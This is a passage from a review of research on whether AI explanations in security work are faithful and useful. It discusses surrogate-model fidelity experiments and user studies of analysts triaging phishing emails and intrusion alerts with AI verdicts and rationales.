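*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tests whether a faithful surrogate captures what makes a network accurate, using networks that predict numbers. Its surrogates are global, so one weighted sum has to imitate the network on the whole data set, and the results do not apply directly to LIME or LEMNA.

The surrogate's predictions of medical insurance costs matched the network's with an R-squared of 0.92. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs.

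| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the data | 0.78 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate lost all of the network's advantage over a simple model. This was expected, because on the data used for fitting, no weighted sum can fit the costs better than the one fitted directly to them. A linear surrogate therefore cannot recover what the network gains by being non-linear.

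The size of the loss is harder to explain. On a large sample, the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 would equal the part of the network's squared error that a weighted sum could correct. That part would be 0.11 out of a total of 0.13, which is surprisingly large for a trained network, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in areas with middle incomes. The surrogate's R-squared against the network was about 0.65 both in those areas and in the areas with the highest incomes. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas but more accurately in the highest-income ones. An analyst could not have told from the fidelity score that the network had become unreliable there.

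An analyst can't conclude from a faithful local surrogate that the classifier's verdict is correct. If a malware detector becomes less accurate on new kinds of files, LIME can explain its mistakes as faithfully as its correct verdicts.

### Do explanations improve analysts' decisions?

Analysts may not always notice that a well-explained verdict is wrong. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports an experiment in which 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without help, while another saw an AI agent's verdicts with a short written rationale for each. A further group got the emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent.

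Every queue contained two planted mistakes. One was a malicious email with the verdict "not malicious" and a plausible justification taken from a harmless email. The other was a harmless email with the verdict "malicious".

| Type of email | Correct or wrong | With verdicts and rationales | Without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | correct | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent right | correct | 86% | 65% |
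| Malicious, agent wrong | wrong | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | wrong | 54% | 48% |

The two middle rows show statistically significant differences. The agent helped analysts clear harmless emails, but it also led many of them to clear a dangerous one. They had some reason to trust it, since Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. He recommends that analysts review only the emails the agent flags, because their review adds little to its other verdicts.

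The experiment does not show how much the rationales contributed, because analysts saw them together with the verdicts. The order of the emails may also have mattered, since those the agent classified as malicious came first. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that experts will notice when a plausible explanation accompanies a wrong verdict.

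*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation by having twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students sort simulated alerts into real threats and false alarms. They were right 65% of the time when shown only the AI's confidence, 71% with a written rationale, and 78% with a statement of what would have changed the recommendation. They were right 82% of the time when shown the AI's confidence with an optional rationale, which was not significantly better than 78%.

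The statements about what would have changed the recommendation are the closest to a removal test. Participants spent 21.2 seconds per alert with these statements, compared with 18.4 with the confidence display, and rated the work as more demanding. Less experienced users sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically. The study had no condition without AI output. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company.

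The *ContextBuddy* study (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) did show its participants SHAP values. It reports that 13 non-experts classified intrusion alerts 21.1% more accurately with an assistant that suggested relevant information and presented evidence for and against each type of attack. The assistant's main task was to select the information, so the improvement cannot be credited to SHAP alone, and no security analysts took part.

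None of the three studies tested LIME or LEMNA. A useful trial would randomly assign analysts to see a detector's score alone, the score with the surrogate's top features, or the score with random features. The random features are needed because analysts may trust a score more when any reason accompanies it, even an unfaithful one. The trial would include files the detector misclassifies and record each analyst's verdict.
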